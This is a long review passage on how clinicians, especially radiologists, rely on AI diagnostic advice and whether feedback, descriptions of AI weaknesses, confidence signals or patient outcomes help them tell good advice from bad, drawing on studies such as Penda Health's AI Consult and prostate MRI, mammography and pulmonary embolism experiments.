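Software can now comment on a clinician's work while she is still with the patient. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool called AI Consult at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. The tool checks each part of the patient's record, such as the history or the diagnosis, as the clinician finishes it. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one means there is advice she can choose to open, and a red one warns of a serious problem. She must acknowledge a red warning before she can continue, but the decision is still hers.

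The study covered 39,849 visits, and about half of the clinicians used the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with access to it. Later, 3.8% of those clinicians' patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians didn't have the tool, but this difference could be due to chance.

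Seven of the study's 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and the tool ran on the company's GPT-4o model. Ten others worked for Penda, which developed the tool with the supplier of its records system. The physicians' independent ratings reduce the risk of bias but don't remove it.

In the group with the tool, the share of visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study. The tool checks what the clinician has already written, so the first warning roughly measures her work before she receives advice. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered warnings. If so, repeated comments on specific errors changed practice more than a summary of past results typically does.

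The fall in warnings may have other explanations. Penda kept adjusting the tool during an initial period of the study, and the frequency of warnings depended heavily on where it set the thresholds. Clinicians may also have learned to write fuller notes without changing their care, since missing information such as vital signs could trigger a warning. Fewer warnings may also overstate the improvement, because they reflect the tool's own classification of each visit. When GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, evaluated the visits, its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in physicians' ratings.

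Even if the clinicians did learn, they became better at their own work rather than at judging the AI's advice. An earlier version of the tool shows that improving clinicians' own work and improving their judgment of the advice are separate problems. That version gave advice only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda's reviewers found many cases in which clinicians had ignored correct and useful advice. Penda then redesigned the tool and encouraged clinicians to use it, and the benefits grew once the encouragement began.

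Research on automated feedback for trainee radiologists is at an earlier stage. In *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting*, Verdone, Cardall and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare residents' draft reports on breast images with the versions their supervisors finalized. On 100 pairs of reports, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of four senior radiologists in 78% to 91% of cases, depending on the type of error. Radiologists and residents rated 87% of its comments as helpful, but the study didn't test whether residents who received the comments wrote better reports. Kluger and DeNisi criticize an influential 1956 review for treating people's liking for feedback as evidence that it works, and it would be the same mistake to treat these ratings as evidence that the comments improve reports.

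### From changing a habit to choosing between two answers

In most trials of audit and feedback, the researchers knew in advance what clinicians should do more often. But following an AI more often is not clearly better, since a general instruction to do so would raise RAIR but lower RSR.

In round 1 of the prostate MRI experiment, radiologists disagreed with the AI in 181 of 600 readings. If feedback had made them switch to the AI's answer in six percentage points more of those disagreements, about as large as the average gain in the Cochrane review, they would have switched in about 11 more readings.

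| Where radiologists switch more often | Mistakes corrected | New mistakes | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every disagreement | 6.5 | 4.3 | +0.4 points |
| Only when the AI clears a scan they found suspicious | 4.9 | 1.1 | +0.6 points |
| Only when the AI is right | 6.5 | 0 | +1.1 points |

All three gains are too small for an experiment with eight radiologists to detect, so the feedback may have worked about as well as it usually does in medicine even though the experiment found no benefit. But the table also shows that an effect of the usual size would help little here, even if radiologists switched only when the AI was right.

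For a larger benefit, feedback would have to change many more decisions, and the evidence from prescribing suggests that this is easier when the recommended change is specific. A radiologist told to "use the AI better" has nothing definite to do, but she could make a habit of looking again before she keeps a suspicious reading that the AI has cleared. A hospital could check whether she does this, though it would also have to watch for cancers missed as a result. The findings on local support and interaction suggest that a colleague who uses the AI well could present the results and discuss a few of the radiologist's own cases with her. Seeing her own scores might help persuade her that she needs the new habit, but she can't learn the habit from them.

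## Whether describing the AI's strengths and weaknesses changes when clinicians follow it

A description of an AI's strengths and weaknesses could help a radiologist choose between her own answer and the AI's by showing her which advice to doubt. The evidence that such descriptions improve decisions comes mostly from people who aren't clinicians, and even among them the gains are inconsistent. In the closest test with radiologists, a short tutorial clearly improved their understanding of an AI. But every radiologist took a tutorial, so the test can't show whether it improved their decisions.

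### Recognizing the cases where the AI is weak

Suppose a radiologist learns that an AI has a sensitivity of 87% for prostate cancer. She knows that it misses about one cancer in eight, but she can't tell which of its negative results to doubt. If she learns instead that it misses small lesions in the transition zone, she can keep her own answer when she suspects such a lesion and follow the AI in other cases.

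In the invented example from earlier, she and the AI are both right on 60 of 100 scans and disagree on 30. Suppose that in 8 of those 30 she suspects a small transition-zone lesion where the AI flags nothing. Suppose also that she is right in 7 of those 8, and that the AI is right in 19 of the other 22.

| How she uses the description | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and always follows the AI | 100% | 0% | 80% |
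| Recognizes all 8 cases and keeps her answer | 95% | 70% | 86% |
| Recognizes only 4 of the 8 | 98% | 35% | 83% |

The description is equally accurate in every row, but it loses half its benefit if the clinician recognizes only half of the cases it applies to. This could easily happen with features such as shape and margins, for which van Winkel and colleagues found poor agreement between radiologists.

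A description of what the AI misses helps only with lesions the radiologist has noticed. If she and the AI both overlook a small lesion, nothing reminds her that the AI tends to miss lesions of that kind. She could recheck the transition zone whenever the AI finds nothing, but that takes extra time. Descriptions of false alarms are easier to apply, because the software marks the suspicious spot and she can see whether it is the kind the AI often gets wrong.

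### Figures and warnings that apply to every case

The simplest way to describe an AI is to give its overall accuracy. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which an AI's stated accuracy affected people's trust in it, but the effect faded quickly once they saw the AI in use. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had also seen favourable figures, and still gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

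A general warning about AI has the same limitation as an overall figure, since it applies equally to good and bad advice. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tested such warnings as attitudinal priming, an attempt to put people in a particular frame of mind before a task. Radiologists watched either no video or one in which experts in medical AI and imaging presented facts about AI's potential in diagnosis, its pitfalls, or both.

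The radiologists then read 15 mammograms and scored each breast on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They were shown a suggested score for each breast. They believed these suggestions came from a real AI, but the researchers had written them. Of the 30 suggestions, 22 were right and 8 were one or two points too high or too low.

The videos made no significant difference to the radiologists' errors. In this experiment and a parallel one on explanations, with 92 radiologists in total, 78% of scores were right when the AI's suggestion was right and only 28% when it was wrong. Radiologists had to click a button to see the suggestions, and did so for 84% of the mammograms. No group read all the mammograms without AI, so some of the gap in accuracy may exist because the breasts with wrong suggestions were harder to score. But the radiologists' average errors tended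 to match the AI's in direction and size, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone.

A warning that succeeded in making radiologists follow the AI less could easily have made their scores less accurate. Suppose a radiologist who would have accepted all 30 suggestions, 22 of them right and 8 wrong, becomes suspicious and rejects one in ten at random. On average she rejects 2.2 right suggestions and 0.8 wrong ones, and rejecting a wrong one helps only if she then picks the right score. To benefit, she has to doubt the wrong suggestions more than the right ones, and a video about the pitfalls of AI in general doesn't help her identify which are wrong.

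The experiment is weaker evidence that warnings have no effect at all. The 92 radiologists were split into seven groups, averaging 13 each, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. More than half of them read fewer than ten mammograms a week, and radiologists who read more might respond differently.

### Descriptions of particular weaknesses

Clinicians do want more specific information. *Hello AI* (Winter and Wilcox, 2019) reports interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw an AI's predictions for prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the AI's strengths and limitations, its "subjective point-of-view" and what its developers had designed it to optimize. They compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for second opinions, including how those colleagues' standards fit with their own.

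The interviews show what pathologists asked for, but not whether it would improve their decisions. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten British radiologists were more willing to adopt an AI that came with explanations, including general information about how it worked. That study doesn't test the effect on decisions either, because its main outcomes were ratings and interviews.

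*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) did test decisions, but with laypeople. The researchers recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, classified satellite images or identified birds. They worked alone, with an AI's answers, or with the AI's answers and descriptions of its weaknesses.

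The researchers simulated the AI, so they could decide where it failed. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only 2 of 5 items in one weak group and 1 of 5 in another. For hotel reviews, the weak groups were very short reviews and those with many exclamation marks. People in the description condition saw a note such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" whenever an item belonged to a weak group.

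People with the AI and the notes did better than unaided people on reviews (by 6 to 22 percentage points, the 95% interval) and on birds (by 0 to 16 points). On satellite images there was no significant difference, probably because unaided people were already right about 90% of the time. But overall accuracy didn't differ significantly on any task between people who had the AI with the notes and people who had it without them, which is the comparison that tests the notes. With about 25 people in each group, only a large difference would have been significant.

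The notes clearly helped with one group of birds, two similar kinds of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these than unaided people, but people who also saw the notes did not. People could tell the woodpeckers apart once they knew not to accept the AI's answer.

With hotel reviews, the notes didn't improve accuracy on either of the groups where the AI was weak. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know what to do when the AI was probably wrong. Yet each review was either genuine or fake, so if the AI was right 20% of the time, the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answer in the weak groups would have got 26 of 30 right (87%). Participants averaged less than the AI's own 73%.

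AI support that gives a yes-or-no answer about cancer could have the same problem. Giving clinicians an instruction such as "keep your own answer when you suspect a small lesion in the transition zone" may therefore be more useful than telling them how accurate the AI is for such lesions.

The experiment also made the task easier than it would be in a clinic, because the notes appeared on exactly the cases they applied to, so nobody had to remember a description or recognize when it was relevant. Hospital software could display similar notes for features it can measure, such as breast density, but not for a lesion it failed to detect.

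### Teaching with examples

A clinician may find it easier to recognize an AI's weaknesses if she has seen examples of them. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag tested this idea with 150 online workers, who either answered questions about Wikipedia passages themselves or left them to an AI. The researchers simulated an AI that was perfect on some topics and always wrong on others, because they had found only a few small areas where the real AI they planned to use was weak.

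One group of 50 worked through nine teaching examples. After answering each one, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer and whether they should have left the question to the AI. They also saw related examples and typical words for that type of question, then wrote a rule for themselves. Their rules stayed on screen during a test of 15 new questions.

The taught group scored 58.2 out of 100 for how closely their final answers matched the right ones, and an untaught group scored 57.6. This comparison puts the taught group at a disadvantage, because only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

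Only 25 of the 50 taught participants worked out the right lessons. Some of the others concluded too broadly, for example, that the AI was good at questions about people when it was only good at questions about musicians. Participants who learned the right lessons scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest, but they may have scored higher because they were more careful workers.

Even those 25 often failed to apply the rule they had learned, although it was on screen and the AI's mistakes followed topics exactly. Someone who left the AI only the topics it always got right would have scored close to 100 on those questions. These participants scored 53.4 on the questions they left to it, barely better than the 46.7 the AI scored over the whole test.

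#### A tutorial for radiologists

*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar approach with 20 radiologists and trainees from seven Dutch hospitals. The AI looked for nodules (small growths) in the lungs on CT scans and estimated whether they were malignant. The radiologists took a tutorial on what it could and couldn't do, based on three scans that included obvious cancers, false alarms and nodules it had missed. Half of them also answered four questions about the AI and received feedback on their answers.

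The radiologists correctly answered an average of 5.7 out of 11 questions about the AI's capabilities before the tutorial and 8.6 afterwards (p < 0.001). This is good evidence that clinicians change their beliefs when they receive information, which is one premise of the argument for feedback. It also shows that radiologists can start with quite a poor understanding of an AI's abilities, although many of them may have answered "I do not know", which counted as wrong.

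The radiologists then read seven more scans, first alone and then with the AI's output. Their use of the AI's advice didn't differ significantly between the two versions of the tutorial. In 140 readings, they changed the number of nodules 27 times, the probability of cancer 32 times and the recommended follow-up 12 times. Of the 12 changes in follow-up, 7 corrected a wrong recommendation and 1 replaced a right one with a wrong one.

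Those changes look sensible, but Ewals and colleagues had no group without a tutorial, so the radiologists might have made the same changes anyway. The researchers also predicted that radiologists who answered the extra questions would use the AI's recommendations more often, but that would not have shown they were using them better, particularly if the tutorial had taught them when to reject the advice. All of the patients on the test scans had lung cancer, so there was little chance to see whether radiologists resisted false alarms about patients without it.

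Some radiologists noticed that the AI gave different probabilities of cancer to nodules that looked alike. If an AI's mistakes depend on differences that a radiologist can't see, no list or set of examples will help her predict them.

#### Examples beside each case

Software can also show examples while the clinician is deciding. In Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues' *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), 69 physicians, including 25 radiologists, diagnosed chest X-rays. They saw the AI's diagnosis beside some of the X-rays, along with four confirmed images of that disease. The physicians could check the diagnosis against these images, but they learned nothing about the AI's record because the images were not examples of its mistakes.

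| What the physicians saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| AI's diagnosis and highlighted area | 65% | 25% |
| AI's diagnosis and example images | 69% | 27% |

The AI was right on two-thirds of the cases, so physicians' overall accuracy works out to about 55% with the example images and 52% with the diagnosis alone. A difference this small could be due to chance. The example images also didn't visibly help physicians when the AI was wrong. But accuracy on those cases was just as low without AI, so the physicians probably couldn't have diagnosed many of them even if they had known the AI was wrong.

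### Rules learned from past decisions

Half of the online workers had failed to work out the right lessons from examples, so the next step was to write the lessons for them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built software that does this in four steps:

1. Researchers collect cases with known answers, people's answers without the AI, the AI's answers, and a record of when people chose to rely on it.
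2. The software searches for groups of similar cases in which people should change how they use the AI.
3. A language model describes each group in words, then refines the description using cases that it wrongly included or left out.
4. People learn the resulting rules before they start work.

The software chooses groups by how many mistakes a rule would prevent:

$$G(N)=\sum_{i\in N}\Big[\,l\big(y_i,H_{R_0}(x_i,a_i)\big)-l\big(y_i,H_{\hat R}(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

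Here $N$ is a group of cases, $x_i$ is a case, $a_i$ is the AI's advice, and $y_i$ is the true answer. $H_{R_0}$ is the decision people make now, and $H_{\hat R}$ is the decision they would make if they followed the rule. If the loss $l$ is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, $G$ is the number of mistakes avoided.

This measure is higher for rules that would change what people do. If radiologists already overrule the AI on small transition-zone lesions, a rule to do so has a $G$ of zero, however accurate it is. Some radiologists in the prostate MRI experiment had already called that zone a weak spot, so describing it might have changed little.

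The researchers tested the method on two non-medical tasks. When people looked for traffic lights in noisy images, learning the rules raised accuracy by 5.2% compared with no training. When people answered multiple-choice questions, training had no effect, and showing people only a recommendation to use or ignore the AI on each question made performance worse.

In both experiments, people also saw a card with information on human and AI performance, so the gain on traffic lights seems to come from adding the rules to overall scores. The feedback page for prostate MRI lacked such rules. The traffic light gain is the most encouraging result for descriptions of AI behaviour, but the rules failed on the other task, which shows that their benefit depends on the kind of problem.

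A hospital could write rules like these from readings pooled across many radiologists, without needing a precise error profile for each one. But software that groups similar images may not find features that a radiologist can recognize.

### A reliability signal on each case

A reliability signal from the software shows clinicians how far to trust its output on the current case, so they don't have to recognize where the AI is weak. This could be especially useful when an AI wrongly marks a case as normal. In a test with 60 mammograms reported in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), radiologists without AI had 32% higher sensitivity on such cases than radiologists with it.

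In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, radiologists judged suspicious breast findings with an AI's help, and their willingness to change a diagnosis depended mostly on how certain the AI was. Their accuracy rose by 2.8% when they saw both the AI's certainty and a heatmap of the areas that influenced its output, but the heatmap alone brought no improvement. The study probably included very few radiologists, because the p-values for its correlations between their personalities and their changes of mind fit a sample of four.

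The AI's confidence signal helps only if the AI is right more often when it is more certain, which isn't always the case. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test of 16 models on 200 radiology cases, in which many of the models gave wrong diagnoses with full confidence. The models included general-purpose chatbots, so the result may not apply to software made for one kind of scan.

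Even an accurate confidence signal can be confusing. The lung software that Ewals and colleagues used labelled its confidence low, medium or high. A nodule it classified as malignant with high confidence had only a 38% probability of cancer, while its low-confidence benign classifications were right 94% of the time. The screen also showed these percentages, but a radiologist who looked only at the labels could easily have trusted the wrong predictions.

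#### The three-zone system for mammograms

*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a more explicit signal of when to rely on the AI, which Manisha Bahl and colleagues presented at the RSNA conference in December 2026. Their system labels its prediction for each mammogram as a reliable positive, a reliable negative or uncertain, and radiologists should rely on their own judgement when it is uncertain.

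| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted reading | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with three zones | 95% | 94.6% |

Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct. The article's summary gives the new system's sensitivity as 93% rather than 95%. Specificity, AUROC and the share of positive results that were correct didn't differ significantly from unassisted reading.

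It is unclear how much of this improvement came from changes in radiologists' decisions. Bahl's call for "larger reader studies" suggests that radiologists did use the system, but Hall describes the 95% as the system's sensitivity and doesn't give the number of readers or mammograms. If the figure left out cases in the uncertain zone, it would cover only cases that were easy for the AI, and comparing it with unassisted reading of all cases would be unfair. The results also don't show how often radiologists changed their decisions to follow correct advice or rejected wrong advice.

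The test set also had a much higher proportion of patients with cancer than ordinary screening does. For any plausible specificity, the figures in the table imply that roughly half of the patients had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in screening.

#### Using uncertainty to assign cases

A hospital can also use an AI's uncertainty without showing it to anyone. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study in which Sarah Verboom and colleagues applied this idea to more than 40,000 past screening examinations. When the AI was confident, its assessment determined whether the woman was recalled. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram, according to HealthDay's *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload* (2025).

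This would have reduced radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or cancer detection rates. The approach resembles the division of cases that Agarwal and colleagues proposed for chest X-rays, and it doesn't require radiologists to learn when to trust the AI. The study supports using uncertainty to sort cases, but it didn't test whether showing radiologists the AI's uncertainty helps them use its advice better.

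## Whether clinicians learn from outcomes and whether any change lasts

Clinicians who regularly learn their patients' true diagnoses might work out an AI's weaknesses without being given scores or a written description. But they learn the true diagnosis in few of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. In experiments, students who saw the right answer immediately changed how much they followed an AI's advice, but not by telling good advice from bad. Physicians who saw only whether their patients recovered kept believing an AI that was wrong. No study seems to have tracked clinicians' reliance on AI for months after giving them feedback, so whether any benefit lasts is untested.

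### What learning from outcomes requires

When a radiologist and an AI disagree about a scan, she can learn about the AI from that case only if she finds out the true diagnosis while she still remembers what she thought and what the AI predicted. Even then, she learns very little from one case, since she needs about 24 disagreements with known answers to estimate, to within 20 percentage points, how often the AI is right when they disagree.

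She also has to find out about both the AI's false alarms and the disease it misses. In the prostate MRI experiment, the AI was usually right when it cleared a scan that the radiologist found suspicious, and usually wrong when it flagged one she had cleared. In a clinic, biopsies would soon reveal the first pattern but not the second, because a patient whose scan she has cleared usually has no biopsy. From the cases she heard about, she would conclude that the AI is right in four disagreements out of five, although it was right in three out of five across both kinds of disagreement.

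Acting on this lesson would also make it harder for her to find out when the AI's all-clears were wrong, because she would begin to accept them and send fewer of those patients for biopsy. A cancer that she and the AI both missed may surface years later or never, and if another hospital finds it, she may not hear of it.

### How few answers routine practice supplies

Radiologists and AI rarely disagree about pulmonary embolism, which limits what radiologists can learn from its outcomes. It should otherwise suit this kind of learning, because the disease is acute and radiologists could find out within days who was right. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that the two agreed on 97.8% of 32,501 scans over 18 months at Northwell Health, an American hospital group. That leaves about 700 disagreements, or about 40 a month across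 the whole health system.

In the hospital system that *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* describes, the average radiologist read about ten of the relevant scans a month, and radiologists disagreed with the AI on 3.3% of such scans. At that rate, a radiologist would disagree with the AI about four times a year. Even if she learned the true answer every time, she would need about six years to get feedback on 24 disagreements.

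Radiologists who disagree with the AI would rarely find out who was right. A second scan is one way to find out, but only about 7% of patients had one within 30 days of a disagreement. At that rate, a radiologist would see a second scan about once every three years. Going by the published percentages, only 26 patients in the whole hospital system had a second scan after a radiologist rejected the AI's positive result. On that scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that 17 of them had no clot and 8 had one. Those eight may have had a clot that the first radiologist missed, or a new one.

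Radiologists can also learn from other tests or from a colleague who treats the patient, so these figures understate how much feedback they get. But that feedback can be hard to interpret. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that feedback in real life often comes late, depends on many things besides the advice, or never comes. For example, if a patient feels better after taking blood thinners for a clot she never had, the diagnosis looks correct.

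A hospital could supply more answers by pooling all its radiologists' disagreements with the AI, having experts establish the diagnoses, and showing everyone a selection that includes both kinds of AI error. This would resemble the DVD of explained cases that Geller and colleagues tested. Forty disagreements a month would be plenty for this, but far too few for each radiologist to learn from her own.

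### Physicians who saw whether their patients recovered

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn from outcomes that contradict an AI. The researchers recruited 223 physicians online for two experiments. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. Half of the patients were labeled, supposedly by an AI, as highly sensitive to a new drug, and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

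The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100.

| | Drug works equally well for both groups | Drug doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients who received it | 89% | 78% |
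| "Less sensitive" patients who received it | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians in the first experiment also rated the reliability of the AI's labels, giving an average of 3.65 out of 5. They did so only once, after the last patient, so we don't know whether their opinion changed during the experiment. The ratings had no detectable connection with how differently a physician treated the two groups, which is another reason not to use trust as a measure of reliance.

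The physicians' treatment decisions helped hide the error. Because they gave the effective drug more often to "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of those patients recovered, against 48% of the others (calculated from the treatment rates). Anyone who compared only these overall recovery rates would have thought the labels were right. A physician could see the error only by comparing the two groups among patients who had received the drug.

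That can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment about 70% of each group recovered and the physicians still thought the drug worked better for one group. They had also seen about 18 of roughly 25 patients recover without the drug, and they still rated a useless drug as fairly effective.

Some of the physicians' trust in the labels was reasonable. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With numbers this small, the groups' recovery rates would differ by 14 points or more about a third of the time by chance. Vinas and colleagues also didn't tell the physicians whether anyone had tested the AI. A physician who assumed it had been tested would have good reason not to abandon it after 60 patients.

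The task left out almost everything a doctor normally knows about a patient, so the results may not carry over to a clinic. They do show a weakness of one kind of outcome feedback that is common in medicine. The physicians learned whether each patient recovered but not whether the label had been right, which a biopsy result would show more directly.

### Seeing the right answer straight away

Jones and colleagues gave some of their participants the direct feedback that those physicians lacked. In their largest test of this feedback, 420 psychology undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then received advice from an AI assistant on five of the questions. Some chatted with the assistant for up to five minutes per question, while others saw only a one-line answer from it.

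The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the right answer after each decision. The fifth question was always one that the participant had answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued against that answer. The share of participants who kept their answer on this question therefore measures RSR.

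| Participants who kept their right answer | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, answers shown | 33% | 79% |
| Conversation, answers not shown | 62% | 52% |
| One-line advice, answers shown | 75% | 94% |
| One-line advice, answers not shown | 81% | 84% |

When participants were not shown the correct answers, the assistant's record made no significant difference. They gave up a confident, correct answer about as often for an assistant that had misled them four times as for one that had never been wrong. They relied much less on the misleading assistant than on the reliable one when they were shown the answers.

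But feedback about the good assistant made people worse at resisting its one mistake. After a conversation, 67% of those who had seen the answers gave up their own correct answer, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. A rough calculation suggests this difference is too large to be chance. It is sensible to believe an adviser who has been right every time, and the feedback showed participants how often the assistant was right without giving them a way to learn when it would be wrong.

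A smaller experiment in the same series, with 123 students, suggests the same thing. All the students saw the answers to the first four questions, and the assistant's advice on the fifth was right for some and wrong for others. They switched to its answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. They felt very unsure about the fifth question, so they knew little that could help them judge the advice.

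That experiment also shows that people may be slow to stop relying on a bad assistant. After four wrong recommendations and four corrections, 61% of the students still accepted the assistant's fifth answer. The figure was 80% when the assistant had been right half the time and 95% when it had always been right, and the difference between these two narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.086). No medical AI is always right or always wrong, so clinicians would have a subtler pattern to detect.

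Clinicians know their subject better than these students knew physics, so they might learn more, but experience doesn't guarantee it. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed data that Küper and colleagues collected from 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology. The participants' average RAIR was 10% and their average RSR was 85%. These add up to less than 100%, so the participants showed no sign of telling the AI's good advice from its bad.

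In a similar task about art with 244 non-experts, those who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). People who resist bad advice may just be less willing to take any advice.

### Judging an AI without the answers

Clinicians form opinions of an AI even when nobody tells them whether it was right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers (the staff who take X-rays) to look for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. Participants first judged the images without the AI, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it, and finally saw its diagnosis and percentage confidence. The "AI feedback" in the title refers to this output, so participants received no feedback in the sense used here.

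The AI had done well on its developers' test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in this experiment. Each participant saw three of the 21 and never learned the true answers. On a scale from 0 to 5, average trust in the AI fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among the students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among the qualified radiographers.

The AI was right 57% of the time, so less trust was appropriate, but the participants had little basis for knowing that. They could compare its diagnosis only with their own opinion, and their unaided answers were right about 52% of the time. Some may have noticed heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant parts of an image. Sixteen of the 94 participants gave no final rating, so differences between those who stayed and those who left could also explain part of the fall in trust.

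The lower trust is also weak evidence of learning because three examinations are too few to show whether anyone's decisions changed during the session. Overall, the AI's output raised accuracy by 13.4 points when it was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when it was wrong, so participants were still following some of its incorrect advice.

Taehee Lee and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital ran an experiment that could show whether readers learn to discount a poor AI's advice. A 2026 blog post by the vendor RT Medical, *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, summarizes it. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases alone and then again with advice from one of two language models. One model was right on 76% of the cases and the other on 27%. A reader who noticed the difference should have rejected far more of the worse model's advice by the end, but the post doesn't report whether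 readers' responses to the advice changed over time.

In this study, readers' odds of using the advice well were 3.8 times as high when the model expressed high confidence, and about twice as high if they had expertise in the type of scan. Better-argued explanations lowered the odds of rejecting a correct suggestion by 21% but raised the odds of accepting a wrong one by 71%. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten readers. They suggest that readers judge advice partly by how convincing it sounds, and that impression would still influence readers who were shown a record of past results.

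### Five years with an AI for pulmonary embolism

The pulmonary embolism study followed clinicians' use of an AI for much longer than any experiment did. It covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. Eight sites introduced the software between August 2019 and July 2022, and 187 radiologists read 62,915 scans after it was introduced.

The best evidence that reliance changes with exposure is the early drop in the share of the AI's positive results that radiologists rejected. From the second year, that share stayed roughly level at about 12%. Radiologists overruled 2% to 3% of the AI's negative results throughout.

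Learning from outcomes could explain only part of this change. The average radiologist saw about 13 positive AI results in a year. At the initial rate of 30%, she would have rejected about four of them, and she would rarely have found out whether she was right. She may have learned in other ways, such as by looking again at the spot the AI had marked and seeing a clot she had missed. She may also have worried about being blamed if she rejected a warning that proved correct.

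The fall may not reflect changes in individual radiologists. Those who worked with the AI appear in the data for an average of only 1.7 years, so many of the radiologists in the later figures weren't there at the beginning. The vendor also improved the software's interface while the radiologists were gaining experience, and the yearly averages can't separate the effects of the two.

Among the radiologists who disagreed most with the AI, the pattern was different. The rejection rate at the 95th percentile fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. The researchers suggest that some radiologists deferred to the AI too much at first and later became more independent. The swings could also be due to small numbers, because a radiologist with a typical workload saw about seven positive results a year, and rejecting one more or one fewer changes her yearly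 rate by 14 percentage points.

The study shows that radiologists' reliance on AI can change in ordinary practice and that the change can last. None of these radiologists received organized feedback as part of the study, so it can't show that feedback would cause such a change. It also can't show that the change was an improvement.

### Whether the effects of feedback last

Tests of whether a change lasts include retention over weeks or months, transfer, and whether the change survives an update to the AI. Transfer means that the change carries over to cases the clinician didn't see during the feedback, especially cases of another kind. A change survives an update if the clinician still uses the advice well after the AI's pattern of errors has changed. The most relevant studies measured the following.

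| Study | What people received | How long the researchers followed their behaviour | New cases | Did the AI change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Page of scores | One round of 100 scans | Yes, 50 scans | No |
| Ewals and colleagues | Tutorial on the AI | Seven scans | Yes | No |
| He and colleagues | Tutorial with answers | Six questions | Yes | No |
| Vinas and colleagues | Patient outcomes | 60 patients | Not tested separately | No |
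| Jones and colleagues | Right answers | Five questions | Yes, one question | No |
| Geller and colleagues | Explained cases | Three to nine months | Yes | No AI advice |
| Carney and colleagues | Scores and education | Nine months with a comparison group | Yes, own patients | No AI advice |
| *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* | No organized feedback | Five years | Yes, own patients | Interface changed |

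The studies that gave people feedback and then measured their use of AI advice did so only very soon after the feedback. Geller and colleagues and Carney and colleagues followed radiologists for months, but measured how well they read mammograms without AI advice. The trial by Geller and colleagues found a possible gain from explained cases, which suggests that some kinds of learning could last. It doesn't show whether a radiologist who has learned to doubt an AI's judgement of small lesions would still do so six months later.

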